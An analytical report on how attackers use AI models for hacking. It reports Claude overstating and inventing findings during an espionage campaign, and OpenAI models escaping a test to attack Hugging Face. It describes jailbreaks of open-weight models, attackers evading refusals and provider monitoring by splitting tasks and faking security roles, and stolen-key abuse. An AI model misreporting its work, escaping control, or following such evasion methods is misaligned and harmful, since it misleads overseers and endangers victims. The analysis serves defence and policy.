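Epoch AI combines results from many hacking benchmarks into one index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds that the freely downloadable GLM-5.3 scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the result in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October.

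| Open-weight model | Source | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | UK AISI | Internal tests | 6–10 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK AISI | 70 narrow tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | 70 narrow tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Cyber ranges | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Combined index | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI's figure comes from a different set of tests, so it doesn't show that the gap is widening again. Comparing GLM-5.3 directly with Mythos Preview suggests a shorter gap. GLM-5.3's weights were due at the end of August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. However, GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview only at building exploits and may trail it in other ways.

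A lag in months is also a weak measure of the difference in ability at any moment. A model five months behind is nearly as good as the best when the frontier improves slowly, but after a jump like that of April 2026, the same lag can separate a model that completes exploits from one that never does. Epoch AI made this point about Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose scores were so far above the earlier trend that past lags were a poor guide to how long open-weight models would take to catch up. GLM-5.3 then closed much of the distance within weeks of Kimi K3's failure, so a comparison on a single date can overstate or understate the gap.

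### What the attacker can actually use

UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards before comparing them with Kimi K3, because they wanted to know what the models could do. But a criminal who opens an account gets the public version, which has those safeguards on. An attacker is therefore choosing between the open-weight model and a restricted frontier model. If the restricted model refuses to write an exploit, a less capable open-weight model that will try is more useful to the attacker.

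The earlier arithmetic, with F for the harm from attackers who have the full frontier model and S for the harm when they have the best substitute, can take account of this. Let R be the harm when they use the frontier model with its safeguards on. Attackers will choose whichever of R and S gives them more, so the restriction averts

F − max(R, S)

On ExploitBench, an attacker completely blocked by the safeguards would have scored 32% instead of 76% in July, and 54% from September, with GLM-5.3. The restriction therefore still lowered the attacker's score, but by 22 percentage points rather than 44. If the safeguards block the attacker only partly, R may exceed S, and then the restriction averts even less.

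R also varies from task to task. A restricted frontier model that refuses to build an exploit may still write software for sorting stolen files, since that request looks harmless. An attacker can use it for such work and an open-weight model for the steps it refuses. Benchmarks that use a single model for the whole task don't measure this combination. It would suit skilled attackers best because they know how to divide up the job.

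The safeguards on open-weight models did little to stop testers. Kimi K3 attempted exploits and attacks without being stopped. V4-Pro refused a few of UK AISI's tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, but complied after a few repeat attempts. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests using simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with safeguards on. That suggests R is low for a casual attacker. It is weaker evidence about a determined one, and the Aur0ra hackers got past the refusals of the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

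Low prices can partly make up for lower reliability. If runs are independent, a model that succeeds once in ten runs needs 22 runs to have a 90% chance of at least one success, while a model that succeeds seven times in ten needs only two. The weaker model would be cheaper overall if each of its runs cost less than an eleventh as much. A V4-Pro run costs about a seventieth as much as an Opus run, but V4-Pro is weaker than Kimi K3 and may never complete the attack.

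Repeated attempts are much more useful for developing exploits than for breaking into live networks. An exploit developer can install a copy of the target software and run a model against it all week without anyone noticing the failures. On a live network, each of 21 failed runs would give the defenders another chance to spot the intruder.

The advertised prices also apply only when somebody else runs the model and can see the requests. An attacker who wants privacy has to find hardware to run the model on. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters fill the memory of 35 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. GLM-5.3, with 753 billion, needs about ten, not counting the memory used to process requests. For a lone professional, even GLM-5.3 would be expensive to run for weeks.

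### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking data

Open-weight developers can also restrict their models by leaving out skills before release. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 24 October 2026. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as training went on. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the later reinforcement learning, where the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish, but kept the general programming tasks.

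Moonshot then tested versions trained on filtered and unfiltered data on an unpublished benchmark of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the filtered version on 81.0%.

The removal doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the filtered model still succeeds within three attempts 81.0% of the time. If attempts were independent, that would mean a success rate of about 42% per attempt and 89% within four attempts. In practice, it probably fails some tasks every time, so extra attempts would help less than that. K3.1 Pro was still better at this work than Kimi K3, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

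The effect may be small partly because writing exploits draws heavily on general programming. A model trained to understand how the Linux kernel manages memory also learns much of what an attacker needs. Moonshot did not remove that knowledge, and doing so would have made the model worse at the work its customers pay for.

Moonshot says it does not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It aims to keep them behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If Moonshot keeps to this, a closed developer that delays the public release of a powerful model might also delay the release of Moonshot's weights. But Moonshot itself judges whether its models are behind, partly using a test that nobody else can run.

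Moonshot had promised the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their release the next day. Within a week, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine of the safety organisation FAR.AI had shown in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026) that the model's refusals are easy to defeat. Defeating them does not restore the skill that Moonshot removed.

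Nobody appears to have published an attempt to restore that skill. Restoring it is probably possible, since GLM-5.3's gains came from further training alone, but Z.ai is a large AI company and K3.1 Pro is a very large model to retrain. The two versions differ so little that few attackers would find it worth the effort.

### Small models and the flaws credited to Mythos

Some critics think that attackers don't even need models this large. The best-known evidence is Aisle's test, in which cheap open-weight models recognised a flaw that Mythos is credited with finding, in code that Aisle had picked out for them. The dispute is largely over whether recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is most of the work of finding it.

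One argument for the small models is that a program could split an operating system into thousands of pieces and give each one to a model at little cost. But false alarms could make the results slow to review. Suppose a codebase has 20,000 functions, ten of which contain a serious flaw, and a model recognises nine of the ten. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the sound functions, it produces about 400 false alarms, and only one warning in 45 is real. At an hour per warning, an expert would need ten working weeks to check them all. If the model flagged only 0.1% of sound functions, the expert would finish in under four days. A test that uses only code known to contain a flaw can't measure this false-alarm rate.

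Searches of real software produce many results that people have to sort. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites the research paper behind the CyberGym benchmark, in which AI agents caused 759 crashes in real software. People examined the crashes by hand and confirmed nine zero-days, or about one for every 84 crashes.

noze also points out that CyberGym scores measure something other than finding a flaw. In the benchmark's main task, the model gets a description of a known flaw and has to trigger it. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above Mythos 5 at 83.8%, but was more than 20 points behind it on ExploitBench. Someone who looked only at CyberGym would conclude that the open-weight model had caught up.

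Skill at building exploits also helps with finding flaws, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real, so nobody has to check it by hand. The small models are likely to be weakest at turning suspected flaws into working exploits, and Mythos Preview stood out at it. Kimi K3, a far larger model than Aisle's smallest, got stuck at this stage in Irregular's tests on real software. It did relevant research but did not confirm a flaw that an attacker could use.

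Aisle's result is still bad news for defenders in one common situation, when a software maker publishes a fix. The changed lines show attackers where the flaw was, so they only need to recognize it to get started. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with GLM-5.3 and the Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes Firefox fixes some time before users receive the update. The model identified the flaws from those fixes and built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, using about $1,000 of computing. A victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files and steal saved passwords.

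An individual professional hacker could afford the cost, and restricting Claude or GPT would not have prevented any of it. But an attacker looking for a flaw that no one has fixed gets no such help in finding it, and a frontier model is likely to remain much more useful for that task than a small open-weight one.

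## Where AI replaces skilled labour in long operations

The best evidence that restrictions can hold back experts comes from operations that the model mostly carries out itself. An expert who only asks a chatbot for advice can manage without it, but one whose agents are breaking into thirty organisations at once would need a large team or another model that can work for hours without losing track of the task. Whether a weaker model would be good enough depends mostly on how often it makes mistakes and who corrects them.

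### Reliability over thirty steps

Small differences in reliability compound over a long attack, as they did on UK AISI's simulated company network. If an intrusion has 30 steps and any failure ends the attempt, a model with a 95% chance of completing each step finishes 21% of its runs (0.95³⁰), while one with a 99% chance finishes 74%.

Real attackers, though, can have the model retry a failed step or intervene themselves. The table shows how much this changes the result.

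| Success per step | Runs completed, no retries | With one retry per step | With two retries per step | Failed steps in 30, on average, without retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 29% | 79% | 6 |
| 95% | 21% | 93% | 99.6% | 1.5 |
| 99% | 74% | 99.7% | Nearly 100% | 0.3 |

With two retries per step, even a model that fails one attempt in five completes most of its runs. But these figures assume that each retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt and that the model detects its failures. If the 95% model detected only half of them, one retry per step would raise its completion rate to 45%, not 93%. On a live network, every failed attempt may also set off an alarm.

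A skilled operator can catch the failures that the model misses. If the operator does every failed step by hand, they can finish every intrusion with any of the three models, and the choice of model affects only how much of their time this takes. Across thirty targets, the operator would have to correct 180 steps with the weakest model, 45 with the middle one and 9 with the best. At 20 minutes per step, that is 60 hours, 15 hours or 3 hours.

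A novice who can't tell what went wrong therefore needs a model that rarely fails, while an expert can get in with a worse one but can supervise fewer intrusions at a time. How much a restriction slows the expert depends on how much worse the substitute is. Moving from the 99% model to the 95% one adds 12 hours over thirty targets, which a professional could easily spare, while moving to the 80% model adds 57 hours.

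### Five campaigns

The most detailed records of such operations come from Anthropic, because the attackers ran them on Claude. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group. (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, the company's label for people who misuse AI.) Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report adds GTG-20006, the Russian espionage operators who stole from the North African technology authority, and GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group.

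Two other companies investigated attacks from the outside. *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026) presents Microsoft's findings on attackers who used the agent framework CyberStrikeAI. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers attackers who have moved from simple prompts to autonomous groups of agents, including the operators of a system that Google calls exploit_agent.

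| Campaign | Operators | Scale | What the AI did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Chinese state-sponsored group | Attacked about 30 organisations and broke in to a handful | 80–90% of the hands-on work | Targets, and when to exploit a flaw, use stolen credentials or take data |
| GTG-20006 | Russian espionage operators | More than 20 organisations | Much of the work, from building tools to copying out data | Each target, and changes to the automated workflows |
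| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Reconnaissance, the search for new flaws, and collection of public documents | What to build, how to use the results, and much of the work inside networks |
| CyberStrikeAI intrusion | Unidentified | One internet provider | Unclear | Unclear |
| exploit_agent | Russian-speaking hackers | French websites | Everything from studying a patch to launching the attack | How to set up the system |

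### More targets for the same staff

In the GTG-1002 campaign, people made the important decisions and Claude worked alone between those decisions. Anthropic describes one sequence in which Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it, while the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting a database and sorting it by intelligence value, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes.

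Over the whole campaign, people contributed 10 to 20% of the effort. If Claude's share had taken none of their time, the same staff could have handled five to ten times as many targets. But Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. If an intrusion takes people 100 hours by hand and 15 with Claude's help, they could handle 6.7 times as many intrusions, but only 3.3 times as many if they also spent 15 hours checking Claude's results for each one.

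A leading state group could have attacked the same thirty organisations without Claude. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools, and most of the code it wrote itself was for connecting them to the model. Without AI, it would have had to take people off other work, attack fewer targets, or take longer. The campaign is therefore good evidence that AI helped a skilled group work faster and attack more targets.

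There is little sign that AI made any single attack more likely to succeed. GTG-1002 broke in to only a handful of its thirty targets, a poor result for a state group. RAND's experts gave such groups a better than 80% chance of success against an average technology company when they used an already disclosed flaw. The comparison is rough, because GTG-1002's targets included major technology companies and government agencies, and because Anthropic interrupted the campaign. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, investigated 25 AI-assisted operations that people ran against at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026. These attackers did better than GTG-1002 had a year earlier, gaining access or retrieving data at ten of the organisations, according to EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026). The targets were different, so better models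 may not be the reason.

### Outpacing the defenders

GTG-20006 had even less need for AI to break in. Anthropic considers its evidence consistent with public reports linking the operators to Midnight Blizzard, the Russian group that carried out the SolarWinds campaign before models like Claude existed. Claude helped the group recover faster when defenders detected its malware. Agents monitored whether security products recognised the malware and, if so, rebuilt it until the products no longer did.

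Defenders have long relied on detection to slow attackers, who must spend time replacing tools that stop working. Suppose each version of a group's malware lasts 20 days before security products recognise it, and programmers then need 10 days to replace it. The group has working malware two-thirds of the time. If AI agents replace it in one day, the share rises to 95%. Anthropic argues that AI has shifted the burden of detection back onto defenders, "at least in theory".

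The same operators also spent several days taking apart the stolen software of a drone vision system, which revealed its suppliers and details of an unannounced product. A state service employs specialists who can do this. Claude probably saved those specialists time, or let the group study a product it would otherwise have put aside.

The intrusion at the internet provider was faster still. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026), the attackers were querying subscriber records about seven minutes after the first command Microsoft recovered, and within 13 minutes they had a foothold on three more servers. They kept changing their approach after failures, an example of retries making up for an unreliable model. The techniques were mostly familiar. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) quotes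 Microsoft as saying that much of the work ran in parallel and that only a few hours passed before containment.

A capable team could have done all of this by hand and in parallel, but a lone intruder working by hand would have had to do one step at a time. Speed can raise an intruder's chance of success as well as the number of attempts, because it leaves defenders less time to respond. If defenders need three hours to shut an intruder out, someone who needs a day to reach the subscriber records gets nothing, while someone who reaches them in seven minutes gets the data.

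It is uncertain how much of the speed came from AI. Microsoft tied the attack to a CyberStrikeAI console, but the company says this doesn't show how the operator and the AI divided the work. Its timings also leave out any preparation before the first recovered command, and that preparation may have taken weeks. Microsoft linked seven more attacks, on targets including governments, retailers and railways, to likely use of AI (Geller, 2026, *Attackers use AI to target Linux systems at key firms*).

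### New flaws from a small group

GTG-10007 is the case hardest to reconcile with the view that AI only saves skilled attackers some time. Anthropic places its operators in Changsha, China, and identified two as computing undergraduates. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another. The operators were not novices, but nothing suggests that they had the resources of a leading state group.

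GTG-10007 nevertheless ran the kind of research programme that RAND's experts associated with much larger organisations. Its agents searched for flaws around the clock, even while the operators were away. The group mainly studied a major intrusion-detection product and confirmed several previously unknown flaws in it on its own test machines. A separate workflow for network appliances found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month.

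In the invented example of the well-defended gateway, one expert needed 20 weeks to find a new flaw and build an exploit. At that rate, twelve flaws would take more than four and a half years. The real figure for GTG-10007 is certainly lower, because "possible" zero-days include false alarms and some products are easier to break. Even if only three of the dozen were real, a small group would have had trouble matching that output by hand.

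The effect on victims is harder to establish. The operators tried to use their exploits on appliances belonging to several government organisations. They also got inside a retailer's live systems and took student data from an education-technology company and citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. But Anthropic doesn't say that the new flaws made any of these thefts possible. When the operators broke into networks themselves, they often used weak or stolen passwords and exposed consoles, which a capable student could have done in 2020.

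GTG-10007 would have had trouble finding a good substitute at the time. The campaigns in Anthropic's report ran between December 2025 and August 2026, and Irregular's tests in mid-2026 found that Kimi K3 made progress on real software but produced no verified flaw. A ban in the spring would probably have prevented much of the group's research, though the same ban would have disrupted it less after the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

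### An attack that nobody supervised

Google's November findings describe the most automated of the five campaigns. In *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Otto (2026) explains that the system, exploit_agent, continuously watches widely used software for security fixes. When one appears, the system works out the flaw from the fix, writes an exploit and launches it. Somebody built the system and connected it to models, but Google believes that no person took part at any stage of the intrusion. Victim data on the system's server suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites.

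Skilled attackers already compared old and new versions of software by hand to find the flaws that updates fixed. They had to choose which fixes deserved the effort, and they couldn't work around the clock. An unattended AI system can examine every fix as it comes out, so it covers more flaws and responds faster. It adds little depth to the analysis, because the software maker has already found the flaw.

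*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google saw the same methods in these intrusions as before, such as using stolen credentials and unpatched systems, but at greater speed and scale. Model quality is still a limit. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most didn't work. An attacker who can tell which exploits work loses little time to the broken ones, but an unattended system has to make that judgement itself.

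Google also counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026. The monthly figure was 11 earlier that year and averaged eight in 2025. The increase fits the idea that AI has made new flaws easier to find, but one month is a short period. Google found that disclosures of all kinds of flaws also nearly doubled between January and August, so honest researchers with AI may be finding more flaws too.

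exploit_agent used several frontier models as well as models that its operators ran themselves. Nobody outside the group knows which of them did the difficult work. If the operators used frontier models to write exploits and private ones for routine steps, losing their accounts would have hurt. If they had connected the frontier models only as spares, it would hardly have mattered.

### Autonomy and severity

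Anthropic warns against ranking these campaigns by how little people had to do, writing that "autonomy and harm are separate axes". A person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious compromises in its September report.

A person chose each of GTG-20006's targets, and the group took registry data on over half a million companies and mail from at least eight organisations, as well as the North African identity records. GTG-10007 had thirteen agents collecting documents on a schedule with nobody involved, but the documents were public. exploit_agent was also more autonomous than GTG-20006 and, as far as anyone knows, did much less damage.

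In the formula for expected harm, autonomy mainly increases the number of attempts. The harm per success depends more on what the victim had worth taking. According to Anthropic, AI lowers the attacker's costs but leaves the possible reward about the same, so targets that were barely worth attacking become worthwhile. Suppose an intrusion has a 20% chance of earning $20,000, for an average return of $4,000. A criminal whose labour costs $5,000 per attempt would leave that target alone, but would attack it and similar companies if the cost fell to $500.

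A restriction that takes away AI's autonomy should therefore do most to protect such marginal targets. If Russian intelligence badly wants to enter a ministry, it will still put in almost any amount of labour to do so. The restriction will not make that ministry safer, but it may hinder the spies by forcing them to drop some less important targets to free up people.

Anthropic's risk score partly mixes how attackers use AI with how much damage they do. Guru and colleagues gave their highest score, the maximum of 100, to the espionage campaign GTG-1002. This mainly reflects how the campaign used its AI agent and doesn't mean that it did more damage than groups with lower scores.

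### What a provider can see

A long operation on a hosted model gives the provider many chances to notice it. GTG-1002 split its attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, and its operators pretended to work for security companies. Such requests are hard to refuse one at a time, but Anthropic eventually detected the activity because it was sustained.

If a provider has a 5% chance of noticing an operation on any given day, the operation has a 60% chance of going unnoticed for ten days and a 21% chance of going unnoticed for thirty. The probabilities compound as they did in the thirty-step intrusion, but now against the attacker. This assumes that each day brings an independent chance of detection, which isn't quite true. If the provider can't recognise a particular method, the thirtieth day may be as safe for the attacker as the first. After the campaign, Anthropic extended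 its detectors to cover the patterns it had found.

Scale makes an operation easier to spot. At its peak, GTG-1002 made thousands of requests, sustaining several operations per second, faster than any human team could type. An operator could hide by slowing down, but would lose some of the speed that made the model useful. The operator could also spread the work across many accounts, but these take time and money to obtain, and a provider that detects one may be able to trace the others.

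Faster operations leave the provider less time to detect them. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports a case from Google's research in which attackers had agents plan, build and carry out a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. If the provider had a 5% daily chance of detection, it would catch such an operation in progress only about once in eighty times. Monitoring is much better suited to espionage that lasts for weeks than to a theft that lasts a few hours, unless filters can stop the requests as they arrive. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic has added such blocking to its most capable models for activities such as mass data theft.

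Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own hardware give its developer no such chances, so the developer can't warn victims as Anthropic did in the GTG-1002 case. Victims may still detect the attack themselves, because the traffic reaching their defences is the same whichever model produced it, and Google says that agent frameworks currently "trade stealth for velocity". Attackers may also expose themselves by mistake. Google's evidence on exploit_agent came from a server that its operators had left exposed. But these discoveries depend on alert victims or careless attackers, and the attackers can keep using the model afterwards.

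### Campaigns on monitored models

In all three campaigns in Anthropic's reports, the groups used Claude to steal data from governments and companies despite its refusals and monitoring. These cases show that AI is useful to skilled attackers, but also that Claude's restrictions did not prevent the attacks.

The usual reply is that providers cut the attackers off. Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts over ten days as it worked out the extent of the campaign, and also banned GTG-10007's. Google has interrupted agentic campaigns by disabling accounts and other assets, according to SecurityBrief US. No provider could have cut off a model running on the attackers' own hardware. In September 2025, the best open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier, so GTG-1002 would have had to continue with a noticeably worse model.

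The reply holds for the rest of a campaign, but it doesn't help organisations that attackers have already robbed. Attackers also keep much of what they gained. GTG-1002 apparently handed its access to other teams, and GTG-10007 kept a private collection of exploits. Both groups had their agents keep written records so that they could resume work after an interruption, and another model could presumably read those records too.

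Like the 832 banned accounts, these cases are only the ones Anthropic caught, so they can't show how many skilled groups do the same work on private models. Some state-linked groups are clearly willing to use other tools. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports findings by the security companies CrowdStrike and Kaspersky on Chinese-linked attackers who use ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI. The group behind the attack on the internet provider later replaced its CyberStrikeAI console with a modified copy of ARTEX on the same infrastructure, so changing frameworks evidently wasn't very difficult.

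None of the hacking cases that Anthropic reported in September involved Fable or Mythos. They all involved weaker Claude models, which had fewer safeguards against hacking. Supporters of restrictions can take this as evidence that strict safeguards work, critics can take it as evidence that skilled attackers don't need the best model, and both may be right.

The value of a late ban depends largely on whether the attackers regain access. Suppose a crew breaks into five organisations a month with a frontier model and two a month with the best substitute. Over a year, it would break into 60 with uninterrupted access to the frontier model and 24 with none. If the provider bans the crew after two months and it never regains access, the total is 30, so the ban prevents 30 of the 36 break-ins that a perfect restriction would. If the crew instead gets a new account a month after every ban, and each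 account lasts two months, the total is 48, and the bans prevent only 12.

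## Which models attackers use and whether bans keep them out

Attackers of many kinds, including the state espionage groups that Anthropic caught, keep using hosted models. If open-weight models were full substitutes for closed ones, skilled attackers would have good reason to run them privately instead, where no provider can watch or ban them. Either the restrictions hinder attackers too little to make them leave, or the hosted models are good enough that attackers put up with the restrictions.

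### Models named in logs and reports

Cisco Talos studied prompt logs, files that record a user's requests to an AI tool, from computers that hackers had used. The hackers were mainly writing malware, scaling up criminal schemes or looking for software flaws. Skilled hackers got far more out of the models than beginners, who often produced working programs but couldn't improve them. Most of the models were closed, and some of the hackers appeared to be using compromised corporate accounts, according to Axios.

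The logs are poor evidence of how many hackers prefer closed models. Cisco Talos collected them from programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, which people mostly use with hosted models. A hacker who ran an open-weight model through other software would probably not appear in them.

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is a much broader dataset of published reports. Miessler (2026) explains in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* that he built it to find out how much attackers really use AI. By 17 November 2026, it listed 289 attacks since January 2023, with confirmed evidence of AI use in 146, strong evidence in 110 and thin evidence in 33. Only 57 of the attacks were reported by two or more independent publishers.

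The reports name a model in 119 of the 289 attacks, but the dataset's headline figures don't separate closed models from open-weight ones. Even if all 119 involved closed models, that would be only 41% of the attacks, and the other 170 could have involved either kind.

Many of the incidents are also not intrusions. Ten of the 27 for 2024 are deepfake or voice-cloning scams. Another eight involve ChatGPT, five in February and three in October, as one would expect if a provider published cases from its own service in batches.

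Attackers' own servers are a better source, because investigators can identify an open-weight model from the settings and logs as easily as a closed one. The security company CrowdStrike examined servers that four hacking groups had left open to the internet. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike* (2026), a summary of a WIRED article, the groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with DeepSeek's open-weight models, in attacks between May and August. Two of the groups were fairly sophisticated. One, working in Spanish and English, compromised at least 15 organisations in a campaign against Argentine health care. The other, a Chinese-speaking group, broke into government targets in Brazil and Colombia.

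OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes a similar find. An attacker took over a server and ran AI agents from it, leaving behind more than 1,000 logged sessions and records of break-ins at at least 14 companies. This attacker was probably less skilled, and Kashif (2026) calls them an amateur in *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies*.

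The table compares these cases with another campaign from the autumn and two that earlier sections described.

| Attackers | Source of the evidence | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder at 14 or more companies | Logs on a hijacked server | Claude Opus 4.5, some GPT-5.2-Codex | None reported |
| Spanish- and English-speaking group | Exposed server | Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
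| Chinese-speaking group | Exposed server | Mainly Claude Opus 4.8, some Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek Chat |
| Hacker who tried over 1,200 websites | A researcher who watched the attacks | Claude, through Claude Code | DeepSeek |
| exploit_agent | Exposed server | Several frontier models | Probably the models its operators ran themselves |
| ARTEX operators | Exposed consoles | Less common | Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's |

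Most of these attackers used both kinds of model, which suggests that open-weight models are neither full substitutes nor useless for serious attacks. Attackers may use each model for the work it does best, or keep a second one ready in case a provider bans them. The Chinese-speaking group reached Claude through a proxy service in China and had set up other AI tools as fallbacks.

Very little of this open-weight use was shown to be private. Forlini (2026) reports in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* that the hacker who tried 1,200 websites spent about $5,000 on tokens from DeepSeek and Claude. Someone who buys DeepSeek tokens is normally using a model on a company's servers, and that company could close the account. It is unclear whether a Chinese provider would do so at an American provider's request.

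The model named in a log can differ from the one that answered. In CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned the answers as their own. If so, some attackers who thought they had switched to a Chinese model may still have been using Claude. Anthropic competes with both companies, and nobody has said how often this happened.

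### Attacks missing from the record

Providers can only report misuse of their own services. All the cases in Anthropic's reports involve Claude because Anthropic was monitoring Claude, so they are not evidence of which models other attackers chose. The developer of an open-weight model cannot observe how people use it as closely.

Victims often can't tell which model an attacker used, because an intruder's commands look much the same whichever model wrote them. ITPro reports that after the breach in July, Hugging Face said it did not know whether the attacker had used a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight one. It was neither, because the attack came from OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from a test in which the company had deliberately relaxed their safeguards.

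Reports miss some private use of open-weight models, which makes closed models look more popular than they are. As an invented example, suppose reports name a closed model in 80 attacks and an open-weight one in 20. If researchers are five times as likely to identify the model when it is closed, attackers used closed models in only 44% of attacks involving either type. Nobody knows the true ratio, but it would have to be large for hosted models to be unimportant, given how often researchers find evidence of their use on attackers' own servers.

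This bias makes open-weight substitutes look worse than they are, which favours people who defend restrictions. But the same cases are also the critics' best evidence that some attackers get past restrictions, because the attackers evidently had access to restricted models.

The limited evidence on open-weight models mostly concerns simpler crimes. OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026) summarises research in which the security companies SentinelOne and Censys found criminals exploiting thousands of open-weight models, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The crimes included scams, phishing and disinformation, which need much less ability than a long intrusion. Criminals with a free model good enough for phishing have little reason to pay for Claude.

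The record also leaves out attackers who tried a hosted model, got banned and gave up, because there was no attack to record. If bans stopped six crews out of ten, researchers would be studying only the other four, and the bans would look useless. Researchers can therefore tell from the record that some attackers get past bans, but not what share of them do.

### Stolen and resold access

Many attackers don't sign up for hosted models in their own names. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists two cases from 2024 of "LLMjacking", the hijacking of someone else's access to a hosted model. By 2026, Anthropic was finding criminal groups whose only aim was to get such access. These groups often sell it through brokers to unauthorised resellers, who use each stolen key until it runs out and then switch to another.

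According to Anthropic, a criminal can sell a stolen key, use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, and hide behind the owner's identity. CrowdStrike (2026) likewise reports that attackers target AI systems to abuse access to models and to get computing power.

The cost saving matters more as AI does more of the work. In Miessler's dataset, AI carried out attack work in none of the incidents from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025 and 79 of the 177 from 2026. Agents that attack many targets use a lot of tokens. CrowdStrike found that two of its four groups broke into numerous organisations even with simple agent frameworks. It concluded that the token budget is the main obstacle to running such campaigns at larger scale (reported in Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*).

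The sums are still small. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) describes a researcher who watched the Chinese-speaking hacker break into more than 100 companies' websites. The whole campaign cost $5,000, or about $50 per successful break-in. A crew that makes money from its victims could easily afford that, so people who steal keys are probably running much larger campaigns, have very little money, or mainly want to hide.

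The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50014, use victims' keys in large part to hide. While using one victim's key for three weeks, they compromised a French retail chain, probed another company and kept working on an online shop for stolen payment cards. Their other operations were competent. AI agents did nearly all of the work in one, in which the group broke into a software provider and then took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 of its customers, in about 34 hours.

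The hacktivist GTG-50029 relied for a month on hosted access to Anthropic's models, using keys stolen from its customers. The hacktivist spread requests over several owners' keys so that they blended in with each owner's normal traffic. With this access, the hacktivist took between 12 and 26 gigabytes of data from European political parties and related organisations, including about 140,000 records containing people's political opinions, and built a search engine for exposing the parties' supporters.

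In the OALABS case, the intruder copied a software developer's whole server, including a working installation of Claude. The logs show both the developer and the intruder using the same installation. A provider would find it hard to decide whether to ban the account, because it belongs to a real customer with a long and innocent history.

Banning an account also works poorly against a stolen key, because cancelling the key interrupts the owner's business and the thief may have others. The owner may be the first to notice a problem, perhaps from an unexpected bill. Forlini reports that a hacker broke into user accounts at the AI coding platform OpenCode in October and spent the users' money, with some losing as much as $1,700.

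Resold access is less reliable than stolen keys. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude, but it sent customers' requests to a different model, stole their Anthropic credentials and sold those to other resellers. Keeping criminals off the official service therefore has a modest benefit, because those who turn to resellers risk this kind of fraud.

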